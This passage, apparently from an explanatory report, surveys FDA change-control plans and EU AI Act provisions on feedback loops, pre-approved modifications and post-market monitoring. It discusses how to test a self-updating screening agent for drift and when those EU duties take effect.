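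The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is. That law also limits one kind of bio-creep. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, they must compare theirs with the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. Creep is still possible because once FDA has cleared a changed version in its own right, later devices can be compared with that version.

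The current edition of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three elements. On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI that covers monitoring after release, among other topics. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model (the foundation model) as well as their own. The discussion paper sets no requirements, and comments are open until 19 October.

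### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems that keep learning after release. A publisher's screening agent probably isn't on the high-risk list, but systems that evaluate job applicants are. Three of the Act's provisions are directly relevant to drift.

Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any that remain. For an agent that retrieves its own past verdicts, convincing evidence would include tests of frozen copies over time against correct verdicts that don't come from the agent.

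Article 43 resembles the FDA's plans. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, however, a change to the system or its performance doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

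Neither approach works very well for an agent that writes its own notes every day, because nobody can list those notes in advance. A developer could instead specify what kinds of notes the agent may write and how much its error rates may change in each field. The developer would then need to test the agent regularly to show that it had stayed within those limits.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan, to check that the system still complies with the Act. A provider can't distinguish drift from input shift using records from ordinary use, so it would also need fixed test cases. The Act doesn't specify how many cases to test, how often to test them or how many false alarms to accept.

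These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.
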